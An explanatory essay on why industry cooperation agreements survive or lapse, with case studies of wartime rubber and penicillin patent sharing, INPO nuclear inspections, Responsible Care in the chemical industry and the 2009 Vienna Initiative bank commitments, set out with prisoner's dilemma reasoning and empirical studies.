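The Department of Justice pressed the owners of rubber patents to pool them, then worried about who controlled the pool. In a July 1942 memorandum, Thurman Arnold, the head of its antitrust division, wrote that men connected with a pre-war oil patent pool held key government posts. He found that these officials had decided in Standard Oil's favour wherever experts had disagreed. He thought the evidence serious but considered a normal grand jury investigation inappropriate.

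The government was a party to the rubber firms' sharing agreements and wanted to keep them after 1945, but the companies asked to be released. Fear of antitrust law therefore does not explain why they stopped sharing. Antitrust law may have mattered more for penicillin, where the firms would have had to continue sharing by themselves after the war.

### Why drug companies turned to patented antibiotics

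The penicillin exchange had spread the same methods across the industry, so after the war many companies could make the drug and its price fell. A federal appeals court, in an opinion on the legal database Justia, described the penicillin trade as fiercely competitive, with marginal profits. John McKeen, the president of Pfizer, said that making penicillin and streptomycin, another early antibiotic, was a way to "lose your shirt in a hurry."

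Streptomycin was also cheap because its discoverer, Selman Waksman of Rutgers University, wanted it to be. Waksman had promised Merck exclusive rights to patents from his laboratory in return for research support. After his group found in 1943 that streptomycin worked against tuberculosis, he persuaded Merck to accept a non-exclusive licence instead, which let other companies make the drug.

The streptomycin patent also made later antibiotics more profitable to own. The Patent Office let the substance itself be patented, although it came from a soil microbe, and this opened the way for patents on similar drugs. A 1952 law dropped the requirement that an invention show a "flash of genius," which made it easier for companies to patent antibiotics they found by testing thousands of soil samples. Sampat reports that patent lawyers acting for drug companies helped draft the law.

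The wartime producers now had laboratories and fermentation plants they could use to look for new drugs. Pfizer found oxytetracycline, and Lederle, part of American Cyanamid, found chlortetracycline. These drugs worked against a wider range of bacteria than penicillin, and each company was the only producer of its own drug. In the repeated game, the temptation to defect (T) had risen sharply, since a company that kept a discovery to itself could now sell it alone. The reward for cooperating (R) had fallen, because sharing now offered only a place in a crowded and barely profitable market.

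Some rivals cooperated again, but for a different purpose. Several companies claimed tetracycline, a related drug. Pfizer licensed Cyanamid and Bristol to make it, and Squibb and Upjohn to sell it. Sampat describes such agreements as a way to divide the market and, allegedly, to exclude competitors.

Work on penicillin continued under private contracts. The American government had also paid for wartime research into making the drug chemically rather than from mould, but this produced very little and enthusiasm faded after the war. Beecham, a British company, and Bristol later exchanged patents and manufacturing knowledge to make modified penicillins such as ampicillin. The long dispute that followed between them, over who had first made the key ingredient, ended in 1979.

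Some of the wartime sharing continued in another form after the war. The firms divided the patent rights among themselves but gave the American and British governments free licences. United Nations programmes paid for plants in China, Czechoslovakia, Italy, Poland and Yugoslavia, which spread production to countries whose companies had not taken part in the exchange.

### Why neither exchange lasted

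| | Synthetic rubber | Penicillin |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the plants | The government, which sold most of them in 1955 | Mostly the drug companies |
| Who paid | The government paid for plants, running costs and much of the research | Companies and the government; the government also guaranteed sales |
| What a firm could patent | Its own inventions, with free licences under the pool and later under research contracts | Production processes, which it had to share in wartime, but not penicillin itself |
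| Efforts to continue | Research contracts until 1955 | Free licences for two governments and UN-funded plants abroad |

Rubber had much stronger arrangements for continued sharing than penicillin did. The government owned the plants, paid for the research and wrote the duty to share into its contracts. But an operator received the same fee whether or not it improved the rubber, and it had to share any improvement it made. It therefore had little incentive to invent anything, and was better off saving its best ideas until it could own a plant.

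The aircraft makers also pooled their inventions, but each ran its own business and could win customers with a better design, so they still had a reason to improve their aircraft. Pooling removed the rubber companies' reward for invention because the government had already ended competition between the plants.

Both wartime exchanges also centred on a single product. A drug company could move its best scientists from penicillin to a new antibiotic and so stop sharing without breaking a promise. Goodrich did something similar when it patented a rubber based on a different chemical from GR-S, although the government argued in court that the contract covered that rubber too. The aircraft makers had largely prevented this by pooling future patents as well as existing ones.

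## Reactor operators after Three Mile Island and chemical makers after Bhopal

Following common safety rules takes money and managers' time, and each firm could save both by neglecting the rules while its rivals keep them. American nuclear utilities adopted such rules after Three Mile Island and American chemical makers did so after Bhopal, and both still have them. The utilities inspect one another's reactors, and a company that ignores the inspectors can lose money and eventually its permission to run the plant. The chemical makers did not require outside inspection until 2005, and before then the members of their programme cut pollution no faster than firms that stayed out.

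### Why one firm's accident hurts its rivals

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water, and part of its core melted. President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, and its work helped persuade the utilities to regulate themselves. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit company based in Atlanta.

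Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) recounts INPO's early years, drawing on well over a hundred interviews. The title describes the utilities' position after the accident. Another serious failure at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, so each company's future depended on how the others ran their reactors.

An invented example shows why this gives firms a reason both to cooperate and to cheat. Suppose 22 operators have one plant each. Extra maintenance costs $10 million a year per plant and lowers that plant's yearly chance of a serious accident by 0.1 percentage points. An accident would cost the plant's owner $3 billion and every other operator $1 billion, through closures and stricter regulation. On average, the maintenance saves the plant's owner $3 million a year and each of the other 21 operators $1 million.

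If all 22 do the maintenance, each saves $24 million and spends $10 million, a net gain of $14 million. An operator that skips it while the others do it gains $21 million. If nobody does it, nobody gains, and an operator that does it alone loses $7 million. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with T = 21, R = 14, P = 0 and S = −7. The threshold for d is 7/21, or a third, so even a fairly impatient utility would keep the agreement if cheating were sure to end it.

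But maintenance happens inside the plant, where rivals cannot see it. Operators are also unlikely to punish a careless rival by neglecting their own reactors, since that would put themselves in more danger. They need a way to find the careless firm and penalise it alone.

Chemical makers faced a similar problem after December 1984, when gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, while the share with an unfavourable opinion rose from 40 to 58 percent. The industry's own polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

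The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, responded to Bhopal at the end of the 1980s with a programme called Responsible Care. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists the dangers for any such programme: firms may enjoy the better reputation without doing the work, and the worst firms may be the keenest to join.

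### How reactor operators inspect one another

Every company licensed to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged continuously to INPO, which now has 22 members. Most of its board members are chief executives of those companies. Members pay most of the $110 million annual budget through dues based on how many plants and reactors each has.

They also lend INPO staff, usually for 18 to 24 months. These employees make up about a third of INPO's technical workforce, and INPO expected to borrow another 650 people for short assignments in 2025. The figures come from a chapter INPO wrote for the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published in May 2026.

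The chapter describes a cycle of inspection with these steps:

1. Each month a station sends INPO data on its equipment, output and mishaps. An INPO official who follows about six stations looks for early signs of decline, and the station's managers receive a summary twice a quarter.
2. About every two years a team visits. Full reviews by 18 to 25 experts alternate with smaller visits, and the size of the smaller team depends on the station's record.
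3. Some of the team come earlier, when the station is busiest, for example while a reactor is shut for refuelling. Evaluators also watch operating crews handle simulated emergencies.
4. On site, the team compares what it sees with written standards that often go beyond federal rules. The standards cover 15 areas, from maintenance to the way managers lead.
5. The team lists weaknesses, scores the station from 1 (the best) to 5, and presents the results to the utility's chief executive.
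6. The station corrects the weaknesses, and INPO checks that it has done so. INPO watches weaker stations more closely, and the weakest must follow a recovery plan.

INPO also shares lessons from individual failures. Stations must report the most urgent events within six business days, and every member must act on the recommendations in INPO's two highest grades of event report. INPO also works on recurring faults, such as those in main generators. Between 1999 and 2003, generator failures that cut output or prolonged a shutdown doubled, and emergency shutdowns caused by generator faults rose from about two a year to about five. INPO began sending specialist teams in 2004, stopped once the record improved, and resumed monitoring in 2016 after new problems appeared.

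### How a poor score becomes a penalty

INPO first relies on peer pressure among chief executives. In the 1980s they saw one another's ratings at a closed session of their annual conference, so the head of a badly run utility had to face the people whose businesses it was endangering. According to INPO's present account, the details of each station's evaluation are private and the pressure is more gradual. INPO's chief executive speaks to the head of the utility and then, if necessary, to the utility's board of directors. INPO can also bring a utility before INPO's own board, which includes the heads of other utilities. If nothing else works, INPO can suspend the member.

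A poor evaluation also costs money. Many operators belong to a collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), and have told INPO to send it their evaluation reports. NEIL looks for problems that could affect whether it can insure a plant, and the results affect premiums. Since members pay for one another's losses, they have their own reason to want a careless operator charged more. The higher premium falls only on the company that caused it, years before any accident. It therefore gives operators a way to punish a careless rival, which they could not sensibly do by neglecting their own plants.

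The NRC, the federal regulator, has the strongest penalty. It inspects every plant separately from INPO and places each reactor in one of five categories, the last of which requires it to shut down. If INPO finds that a utility has broken federal rules, it tells the utility to report the breach, and makes sure the NRC learns of it if the utility does not. King and Lenox, who quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", report that INPO has twice given the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

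The NRC also benefits from the arrangement. It uses operating data that INPO collects instead of gathering the same data itself, and it accepts INPO's accreditation programme as a way for utilities to meet the federal rule on staff training.

### The warning signs at Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, showed how far a member could resist INPO. In December 1984 an INPO evaluation found "clear evidence of declining performance" and described the problems as longstanding, according to the *Peach Bottom Chronology* by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. In 1985 an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls.

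The plant kept running until 31 March 1987, when the NRC ordered it to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. In early 1988, after INPO again criticised the company's management, its president resigned and its chairman retired early. The reactors did not restart until 1989.

INPO's inspectors had therefore found the decline more than two years before the shutdown, but that did not make the company correct it. The shutdown put much more pressure on the company, because a closed plant earns nothing and the company needed the NRC's permission to reopen. It could no longer ignore INPO's opinion of its managers.

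The case can count for or against self-regulation. INPO, an industry body, helped remove the top executives of a member company, which few trade associations would attempt. But people lived for two years near a plant that INPO knew was getting worse, and the members' pressure did not work until the regulator acted.

### How much credit INPO deserves

American reactors have a much better safety record than they had in 1979. The median plant's capability factor, the share of its possible output it is able to supply, is above 93 percent. Workers' total radiation dose and industrial accident rate are near record lows. The NRC placed no reactor in any of its three worst categories in its assessments for 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Annual NRC assessments issued to U.S. nuclear plants* (2025).

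The improvement has not been steady. Emergency shutdowns (scrams) reached record lows two years in a row, then rose in late 2023 and early 2024. INPO traced the increase mainly to equipment such as water pumps, turbine generators and transformers. It also wants to halve "consequential events", meaning those that could lead to something worse, by 2030. In its January 2025 account, INPO called this goal challenging. A year later its vice president Jeff Place told Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, that the industry had beaten the target every year. Outsiders can't easily tell which statement is more accurate, because INPO keeps its event reports on a members-only website.

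INPO was responsible for only part of the improvement. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by NEI, the industry's lobby group, credits INPO along with the utilities' safety culture, the NRC's strength as a regulator and its focus on the most serious risks. Utilities would also have made some of these improvements without any agreement, because a reactor that rarely breaks down sells more electricity.

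There is also no control group, because every American reactor operator has joined INPO. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that firms in concentrated industries usually join such programmes almost all at once, which makes it hard to tell what a programme has changed.

What the utilities give up is easier to establish than its effect on safety. Each utility pays about $5 million a year on average, lends skilled staff for inspections of rivals' plants and lets rivals inspect its own. They have done this for more than four decades, including the years after some states opened electricity markets to competition. Their cooperation therefore meets the test for survival in substance, even if some of the safety gains would have come without it.

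### Keeping the reports secret

People who live near a reactor cannot find out its INPO score. Members are not allowed to share the reports with outsiders, and INPO expects them to keep its documents out of lawsuits. The public therefore depends on organisations that know about a problem but might not act on it, as happened at Peach Bottom.

INPO replies that inspectors need frank conversations with plant staff, who would say less if their words might appear in a newspaper or a courtroom. It also says misuse of the reports would make it harder to get information from members. Secrecy probably also helps competing utilities share information. INPO forbids members to use its information for competitive advantage, and members do not exchange data about the power market.

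The reply is strong on inspection. On penalties, its strength depends on whether someone outside the company sees the results and can act on them. NEIL sees the evaluation reports and can raise a utility's insurance premiums. The NRC sees some of INPO's data and, if the utility agrees, can observe some evaluations. INPO therefore keeps its findings from the public but not from everyone who can penalize a utility.

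The arrangement is weaker when the regulator is lax. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the Washington watchdog group POGO, reported that 76 high-priority safety improvements had not reached at least 62 plants, although the NRC had treated some of the issues as resolved since 1978. Publishing INPO's reports might have helped residents and journalists press the NRC harder, but it might also have made inspections less candid.

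### New reactor companies

INPO now has to win over newcomers developing new kinds of reactor, which compete for investors and guard their designs. Place told Gallier that INPO was drafting confidentiality agreements with some of them but had barely communicated with others, many of which plan very small reactors.

The regulator again helps to bring firms in. A new company that takes either of the NRC's two established routes to a licence must satisfy the federal training rule, and INPO is working with these companies to adapt its accreditation process. Some developers are instead building test reactors under the authority of the Department of Energy, and INPO has not decided what to do about them. A serious accident at one of these reactors would hurt INPO's members as much as an accident at a licensed plant, but INPO has much less influence over how the developers run them.

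### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's programme began with ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning, pollution, plant safety, workers' health, distribution, and the handling of products after sale. The association required its members to participate. In the late 1990s, its roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output by volume, although most chemical companies did not belong.

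The codes listed what firms had to manage but set no targets. The pollution code required members to keep reducing waste and releases, but each firm decided how much and how. King and Lenox note that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

Each year a member assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. The association's policy was to expel firms that persistently ignored the programme, but by 2000 it had expelled none. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the difficulty, because it often limits the penalties that competitors can impose on one another.

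Some scholars thought such a programme could work without penalties, because managers who meet regularly may feel ashamed of a poor record, come to share the same standards, and learn techniques that save money. Economists were more doubtful, because a firm could join to look responsible and then do nothing, and its customers and neighbours would have trouble telling it from a firm that had made an effort. King and Lenox tested which view was right.

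### Did members cut pollution faster than other firms?

King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories report their emissions of hazardous chemicals, to follow 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The programme had 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and these firms owned about a third of the facilities.

Because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by the size of spill that triggers a federal emergency report. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry. They classed a facility as dirty for its type if it emitted more than predicted and clean if it emitted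 less.

Firms that joined were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than those that did not. They also polluted more than similar firms. This fits the economists' fear that poor performers would join to shield themselves from criticism, but firms with the most to learn may instead have joined for help.

After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to their sectors. The difference was statistically significant in King and Lenox's main analysis, but not when they compared each firm only with itself over time, though the estimate was in the same direction. The second analysis has little statistical power, because few firms joined or left during the period and a firm that never changes status provides no comparison. A cautious reading is that members did no better than other firms and may have done worse.

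The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, still fell by nearly half over the decade, and they fell faster after Responsible Care began. But the members were improving no faster than before, and the acceleration came from firms outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards those firms. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

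A bigger difficulty is that firms chose whether to join. If they joined because their pollution was unusually hard to reduce, their slow progress would be weak evidence about the programme's effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore looked for factors that affected a firm's decision to join but not the pollution at the plant under study. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make the whole company more likely to join Responsible Care without directly changing emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana. The Louisiana plant's later record can then help to show the effect of membership. The method assumes that Dow does not transfer cleaner technology from one plant to the other.

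The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), covers 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with statistically equivalent plants whose owners had not joined. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the gap equals three to four years of normal progress.

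The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The earlier version, which covered 2,735 plants, found no reduction on average, and it found an increase of 7 to 9 percent only in some calculations, which used pollution per employee. None of this work found that Responsible Care members had cut pollution faster than similar firms. The programme therefore survived for at least its first decade without the improvement in pollution it had promised.

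### Accidents and government inspections

The evidence on accidents is much more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3 percent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66, but even that implied savings of $180 million a year.

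The estimates differ enough that the true effect remains uncertain, but both show fewer accidents in years when members faced no required inspections. One likely reason is that an accident can destroy a firm's own equipment, stop its production and bring lawsuits, so a manager who learns a safer method from another company has good reason to use it. Much of the harm from routine emissions, however, falls on other people, and a firm can pollute for years without paying for it. Sharing knowledge was probably enough only where safety saved the firm more than it cost.

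Members also received a benefit they did not have to earn. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?*, found that members had fewer planned inspections from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety agency, and that these inspections may have been more lenient. Planned inspections are the only kind that a plant's current record does not trigger. Membership did not lower the overall chance of an inspection.

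A chemical company could gain some relief from regulators simply by joining Responsible Care, but a utility that belongs to INPO still faces the NRC's full inspection programme. INPO can also draw the NRC's attention to a plant.

### Outside auditors from 2005

The association added a voluntary review by other companies in 1996, but it changed the programme much more in 2002, after it had been renamed the American Chemistry Council. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) cites an estimate that laws and regulations covered 75 percent of the original Responsible Care activities by 2002, up from 13 percent in 1988, so members were getting credit for many things they had to do anyway.

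The industry replied to King and Lenox's findings in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited the research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care.

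Certification became compulsory in 2005. Independent auditors had to visit each member's headquarters and a sample of its plants by the end of 2007, and members must renew the certificate every three years. The auditors check that the company has a system for setting and pursuing safety and environmental goals, but the company chooses the goals, and the auditors do not set a limit on emissions.

Two studies tested whether certification worked by comparing changes at members' plants after 2005 with changes at other chemical plants over the same period. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) followed 1,136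 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents.

Certification may have had some effect despite these two results. The data end only three years after the deadline for the first audits, and major accidents are so rare that a modest improvement would be hard to detect. If membership had already prevented many accidents in the 1990s, auditors also had less left to improve. But certification was supposed to correct the programme's main weakness, and the emissions study found no sign that it made members cleaner.

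### Inspection without a penalty

The two industries differ in size and competition as well as in their inspectors. INPO has only 22 members, while well over a thousand firms make chemicals. Government regulation long limited competition between electric utilities, so they lost less by helping one another. King and Lenox mention both differences, along with the NRC's power to punish, and any of the three could explain part of INPO's success.

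The 2005 change is a cleaner comparison because it happened within one industry. The association sent in outside auditors, but members' emissions did not change as a result. It still set no performance level that firms had to reach, and a firm that polluted too much faced no equivalent of NEIL's premiums or an NRC shutdown order.

Peach Bottom is another example of the same gap. INPO's inspectors examined how people ran the plant and found the right problem, but the company did not fix it until closure made delay expensive. Inspection lets the other members see who is breaking the rules, and a penalty gives the offender a reason to stop. The clothing brands that signed safety agreements after the Rana Plaza collapse went further by making their promises contracts that outsiders could enforce.

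Penalties matter most for duties that cost a firm more than they return to it, like the $10 million of maintenance that saves its owner only $3 million. The fall in chemical accidents suggests that firms will keep some safety promises without a penalty, but they might have taken those precautions without any agreement, once they knew how.

Responsible Care lasted even though it changed its members' emissions so little, partly because membership demanded little of them. Members set their own targets, assessed their own progress and ran almost no risk of expulsion, while they gained a better reputation and fewer planned inspections. They had no reason to leave or to do much beyond remaining members.

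## Banks that promised not to leave eastern Europe, 2009

In 2009 seventeen western European banks promised to keep their money in five countries of central and eastern Europe, although each had reason to take it out. Such promises are easier for rivals to check than a reactor operator's maintenance, because moving money out of a country leaves a record in a bank's accounts. Most of the seventeen lent more steadily in the five countries than other foreign banks did, until the crisis eased and the promises lapsed.

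Groups such as UniCredit of Italy, Erste and Raiffeisen of Austria and KBC of Belgium owned most of the banking business in much of eastern Europe. According to IMF economists in the European Investment Bank's *Ten years of the Vienna Initiative* (2019), large European banks had put about $560 billion into the region during the boom that ended in 2008.

### Why each bank wanted to leave first

The parent banks ran short of cash after Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, collapsed in September 2008. Some of the governments that rescued them also pressed them to lend to customers at home. In the IMF's *Agreement with Banks Limits Crisis in Emerging Europe* (2009), Erik Berglöf, chief economist of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), explained that a bank expecting others to cut back would want to cut back first, if only to avoid being locked in after the others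 had left.

A rush to leave would have hurt all the banks, because so many of their customers had borrowed in foreign currencies. Loans in euros, Swiss francs and other foreign currencies made up 61 percent of bank lending in Hungary in 2008 and 85 percent in Latvia. A joint exit would have pushed down local currencies, and borrowers paid in those currencies would have owed far more in local terms. Many would have defaulted, and the banks' subsidiaries would have lost much of their value. Some parent groups had lent so much in the region that the losses could have bankrupted them.

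Suppose several banks have each lent €10 billion in one country. If all stay, each loses €1 billion in the recession. If all leave, the currency collapses and each loses €4 billion. If only one bank leaves, it loses €0.5 billion, and if only one stays, it loses €5 billion. Each bank does better by leaving, whatever the others do, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose instead that a bank leaving alone would lose €1.5 billion, because it would abandon branches and customers it had spent years acquiring. Each bank then prefers to stay as long as the others stay. This is a stag hunt, and reassuring each bank that the others will stay can be enough to keep them all in the country.

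The truth probably lay between the two. Berglöf said the banks had a long-term interest in the region and wanted assurances that their competitors would not run. Anne-Marie Gulde of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that cannot meet their foreign payments, believed the banks when they said they would not simply run away. But the banks bargained hard over how much money they had to leave in place, so staying must have cost them something.

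### How the promises came about

On 27 November 2008 the chairmen of six banking groups wrote to the European Commission and the chair of the G20, a forum of large economies. They asked for more emergency funding for eastern Europe and stronger deposit insurance. Julia Király, who led Hungary's delegation in the later talks, complains in the European Investment Bank volume that the letter focused on what the region's governments should do and neglected what the banks could offer.

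Some banks also asked the EBRD for help. Two of its officials, Berglöf and Nagy Mohacsi, write in *Global financial crisis* that it could have dealt with the banks one at a time, but the two of them feared that whole banking systems would collapse. They worked with Thomas Wieser of the Austrian finance ministry, who convened a meeting in Vienna on 23 January 2009. Officials came from the banks' home countries, the countries where the banks lent, the IMF and the development banks. Berglöf suggested the name "Vienna Club", but the participants chose "Vienna Initiative" because membership was voluntary.

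The IMF had its own reason to involve the banks. It was lending large sums to countries in the region, and if the banks had withdrawn, the loans would only have paid for their exit. The banks knew that, since the Asian crisis of the 1990s, European governments had insisted that private lenders share the burden of a rescue. If the banks wanted the IMF and the European Union to keep a country solvent, they had to leave their own money there.

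The banks also received help. In February 2009 the EBRD, the European Investment Bank and the World Bank Group promised €24.5 billion for the region over two years, partly to support the parent banks. The three institutions had lent €33 billion by the end of 2010, and many of the loans required the recipient to stay in the region.

### What the banks signed

The promises covered five countries, all with rescue programmes from the IMF and, in most cases, the European Union. The banks that signed held almost 90 percent of the assets of foreign-owned banks in those countries. Each bank promised, separately for each country, to keep its exposure (the money it had at stake there) above a set level and to give its subsidiary enough capital to absorb losses.

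| Country | Date of the promise | Exposure to keep | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | March 2009 | All of the March 2009 level | Raise each subsidiary's minimum ratio from 8 to 10 percent |
| Serbia | March 2009 | All of the December 2008 level | Add more if needed |
| Hungary | May 2009, with the level set in November | 95 percent of the September 2008 level | Keep subsidiaries prudently capitalised |
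| Bosnia-Herzegovina | June 2009 | All of the December 2008 level | Add more if needed |
| Latvia | September 2009 | At least 80 percent, by a looser understanding | Keep subsidiaries adequately capitalised |

It took six months to settle how much parent banks would keep in Hungary. *European Bank Co-ordination Initiative*, a note by Magyar Nemzeti Bank, Hungary's central bank, lists six parent banks that declared their commitment in May. They did not say how much they would keep in the country, and in June five of them objected that a fixed level would stop them from moving money to where their groups needed it.

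At the final meeting in November, Hungary aimed for 97 percent and the banks refused to go above 92 or 93. According to Király, the two sides settled on 95 percent during a coffee break, after agreeing that Hungarian government bonds would count towards the total. Basing the floor on September 2008 also favoured the banks, because they had increased funding to their Hungarian subsidiaries by more than 20 percent in the last months of that year and could now take the extra money back.

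The banks had asked for a single regional total, which would have let them move money between countries. The officials refused because they could not have monitored a regional total and because it might have spread the crisis to countries outside the programmes. With separate national figures, each central bank could check the subsidiaries in its own country.

No court could enforce the promises, but the IMF and the other official lenders tied approval of their loans to whether the banks signed and kept the agreements. Banks that broke their promises would put at risk the rescue that protected the rest of their investment in the country. The banks renewed their promises when the IMF reviewed each programme, and officials met them to discuss progress. The European Commission (2009) recorded one such meeting, between 15 parent banks and officials from 12 countries, in Brussels on 25 September.

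By then exposure had fallen somewhat in Latvia and Hungary, held roughly steady in Romania and Serbia, and risen in Bosnia-Herzegovina. Although the banks had promised to maintain their full exposure in Romania, all but three groups reduced their funding there before they renewed the promise.

### Did the signatories lend more than other banks?

Gulde admitted in October 2009 that nobody could know what would have happened without the initiative. *Taming the herd?* (De Haas, Korniyenko, Pivovarsky and colleagues, 2015) tried to find out by comparing more than 350 banks in 16 countries between 1999 and 2011. It measured the yearly growth of each bank's lending before deductions for bad loans, so that a bank that recognised its losses promptly would not appear to have lent less.

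The comparison was possible because the banks did not all sign in the same countries. In Hungary, UniCredit and Raiffeisen signed but Commerzbank and Deutsche Bank did not, although all four faced the same economy. Erste signed in Hungary but not in Serbia. The researchers also allowed for differences in the banks' size, profits, funding and loan quality.

De Haas and Tabak report in the European Investment Bank volume that foreign banks as a group were less reliable than domestic ones. Private domestic banks' lending had grown by 41 percent a year before the crisis and grew by 19.9 percent in 2010, while foreign banks' lending grew by only 5.2 percent that year. Among the foreign banks, those that had joined the initiative were steadier. After allowing for other differences, the researchers found that participating and non-participating foreign banks had cut back by similar amounts in 2008,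 before the promises. In 2009, lending by subsidiaries of participating banks grew about 15 percentage points faster across the region than lending by subsidiaries of the other foreign banks.

In the five countries, subsidiaries whose parent banks had signed a letter for that country increased their lending by 10.1 percentage points more in 2009 than subsidiaries of banks that had not signed for any country. They were also 42.2 percent more likely to keep their lending at or above the 2008 level. Total bank lending in the five countries grew by 7 percent in 2009. De Haas and Tabak estimate that without the letters it would have grown by 2 percent or shrunk by 1 percent. This rough calculation assumes that the letters had no effect on banks that did not sign.

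Officials had feared that the banks would honour their promises by taking money out of countries such as Poland and the Czech Republic, which the letters did not cover. De Haas and colleagues found no sign of this. Participating banks' subsidiaries lent more steadily even in countries where their parent banks had made no promises. An earlier version of the study with 1,294 banks, *Foreign Banks and the Vienna Initiative*, also found that participants were relatively stable lenders.

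This finding is good news for the uncovered countries, but it weakens the case that the letters caused the steadier lending, because banks that kept lending where they had made no promise may have been more attached to the region. But participating banks' lending was no steadier in crisis countries where the parent had not signed, as with Raiffeisen in Latvia, which suggests that the specific promise mattered.

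Banking groups may still have moved some money within the five countries. In one comparison, a letter added 23.7 points to a subsidiary's credit growth, but signatories' credit grew only about 9 points faster than that of banks outside the initiative. Participating groups' subsidiaries without letters therefore seem to have done worse than outsiders' subsidiaries. The groups may have taken money from these subsidiaries to keep their promises elsewhere, or declined to sign where they already planned to shrink.

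Glocker and Url (2025), in *The Vienna Initiative as a Signaling Mechanism*, find that banks with weaker balance sheets were more likely to join, which makes it harder to argue that the steadier lending came only from stronger banks choosing to sign. They also find that the initiative reduced the spread of risk among participating banks by reassuring investors. One weakness of the research is that De Haas worked for the EBRD, which helped to create the initiative. The evidence supports an effect on lending in 2009, but its size is uncertain.

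### How the promises ended

The promises were meant to last only as long as the IMF programmes. Financial conditions in the region had largely stabilised by the third quarter of 2009, and by early 2010 the participants had lowered some of the required exposure levels. In Serbia the parents of the ten largest foreign banks reaffirmed their support in 2010, according to the EBRD's *Vienna Initiative*, but all the exposure commitments lapsed when the programmes expired.

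A new Hungarian government took office in 2010 and broke the loan agreement with the IMF and the European Union. This ended the banks' commitment barely a year after they had agreed to keep their exposure to Hungary at 95 percent of its earlier level. The government then taxed the banks heavily and let some borrowers repay foreign-currency loans at an exchange rate that caused the banks large losses. The banks withdrew money slowly at first and faster from 2012, but they put new capital into their Hungarian subsidiaries and let none of them fail.

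Between June 2011 and December 2015, international banks reduced their cross-border positions in the region, excluding Russia and Turkey, by $165 billion, or 6 percent of its economic output. This was almost two and a half times the reduction in the three years after the 2008 crisis.

The lapse of the promises does not explain all of this. The euro crisis had weakened the parent banks, and their home regulators wanted them to hold more capital. In November 2011 Austria limited new lending by its banks' main foreign subsidiaries to 110 percent of new deposits, without consulting the countries affected. Demand for loans was weak, and many borrowers owed too much. Local savings also replaced some of the parents' money, so between 2008 and 2015 foreign banks' total claims in the region fell by only about 20 percent, while their funding from abroad fell by about 40 percent. With local deposits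 funding more of its loans, a country also had less to lose if any one bank left.

### A forum without promises

Officials relaunched the Vienna Initiative on 16 January 2012 because they worried that other regulators would copy Austria. They met without the banks and briefed them the next day. They accepted that the banks had to shrink and tried only to prevent a disorderly retreat, mainly by persuading regulators in different countries to consult one another. The banks made no new promises about exposure. Members could take part in any of the work without endorsing its recommendations. Smaller meetings for individual countries were also designed only for discussion, and they soon petered out.

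The forum could discuss a bank's sale of government debt but could not stop it. In 2013 the governor of the central bank of Albania, which had not been one of the five countries, complained that Raiffeisen's Albanian subsidiary had very quickly sold government debt worth 3 percent of the country's annual output to help the group meet its capital target.

Critics also thought the initiative was too kind to the banks. In *Vienna Initiative*, the campaign group Bankwatch accused it of regulatory capture, meaning that regulators had come to serve the industry they oversee. The group pointed out that the authorities had given western banks more time to meet their capital targets.

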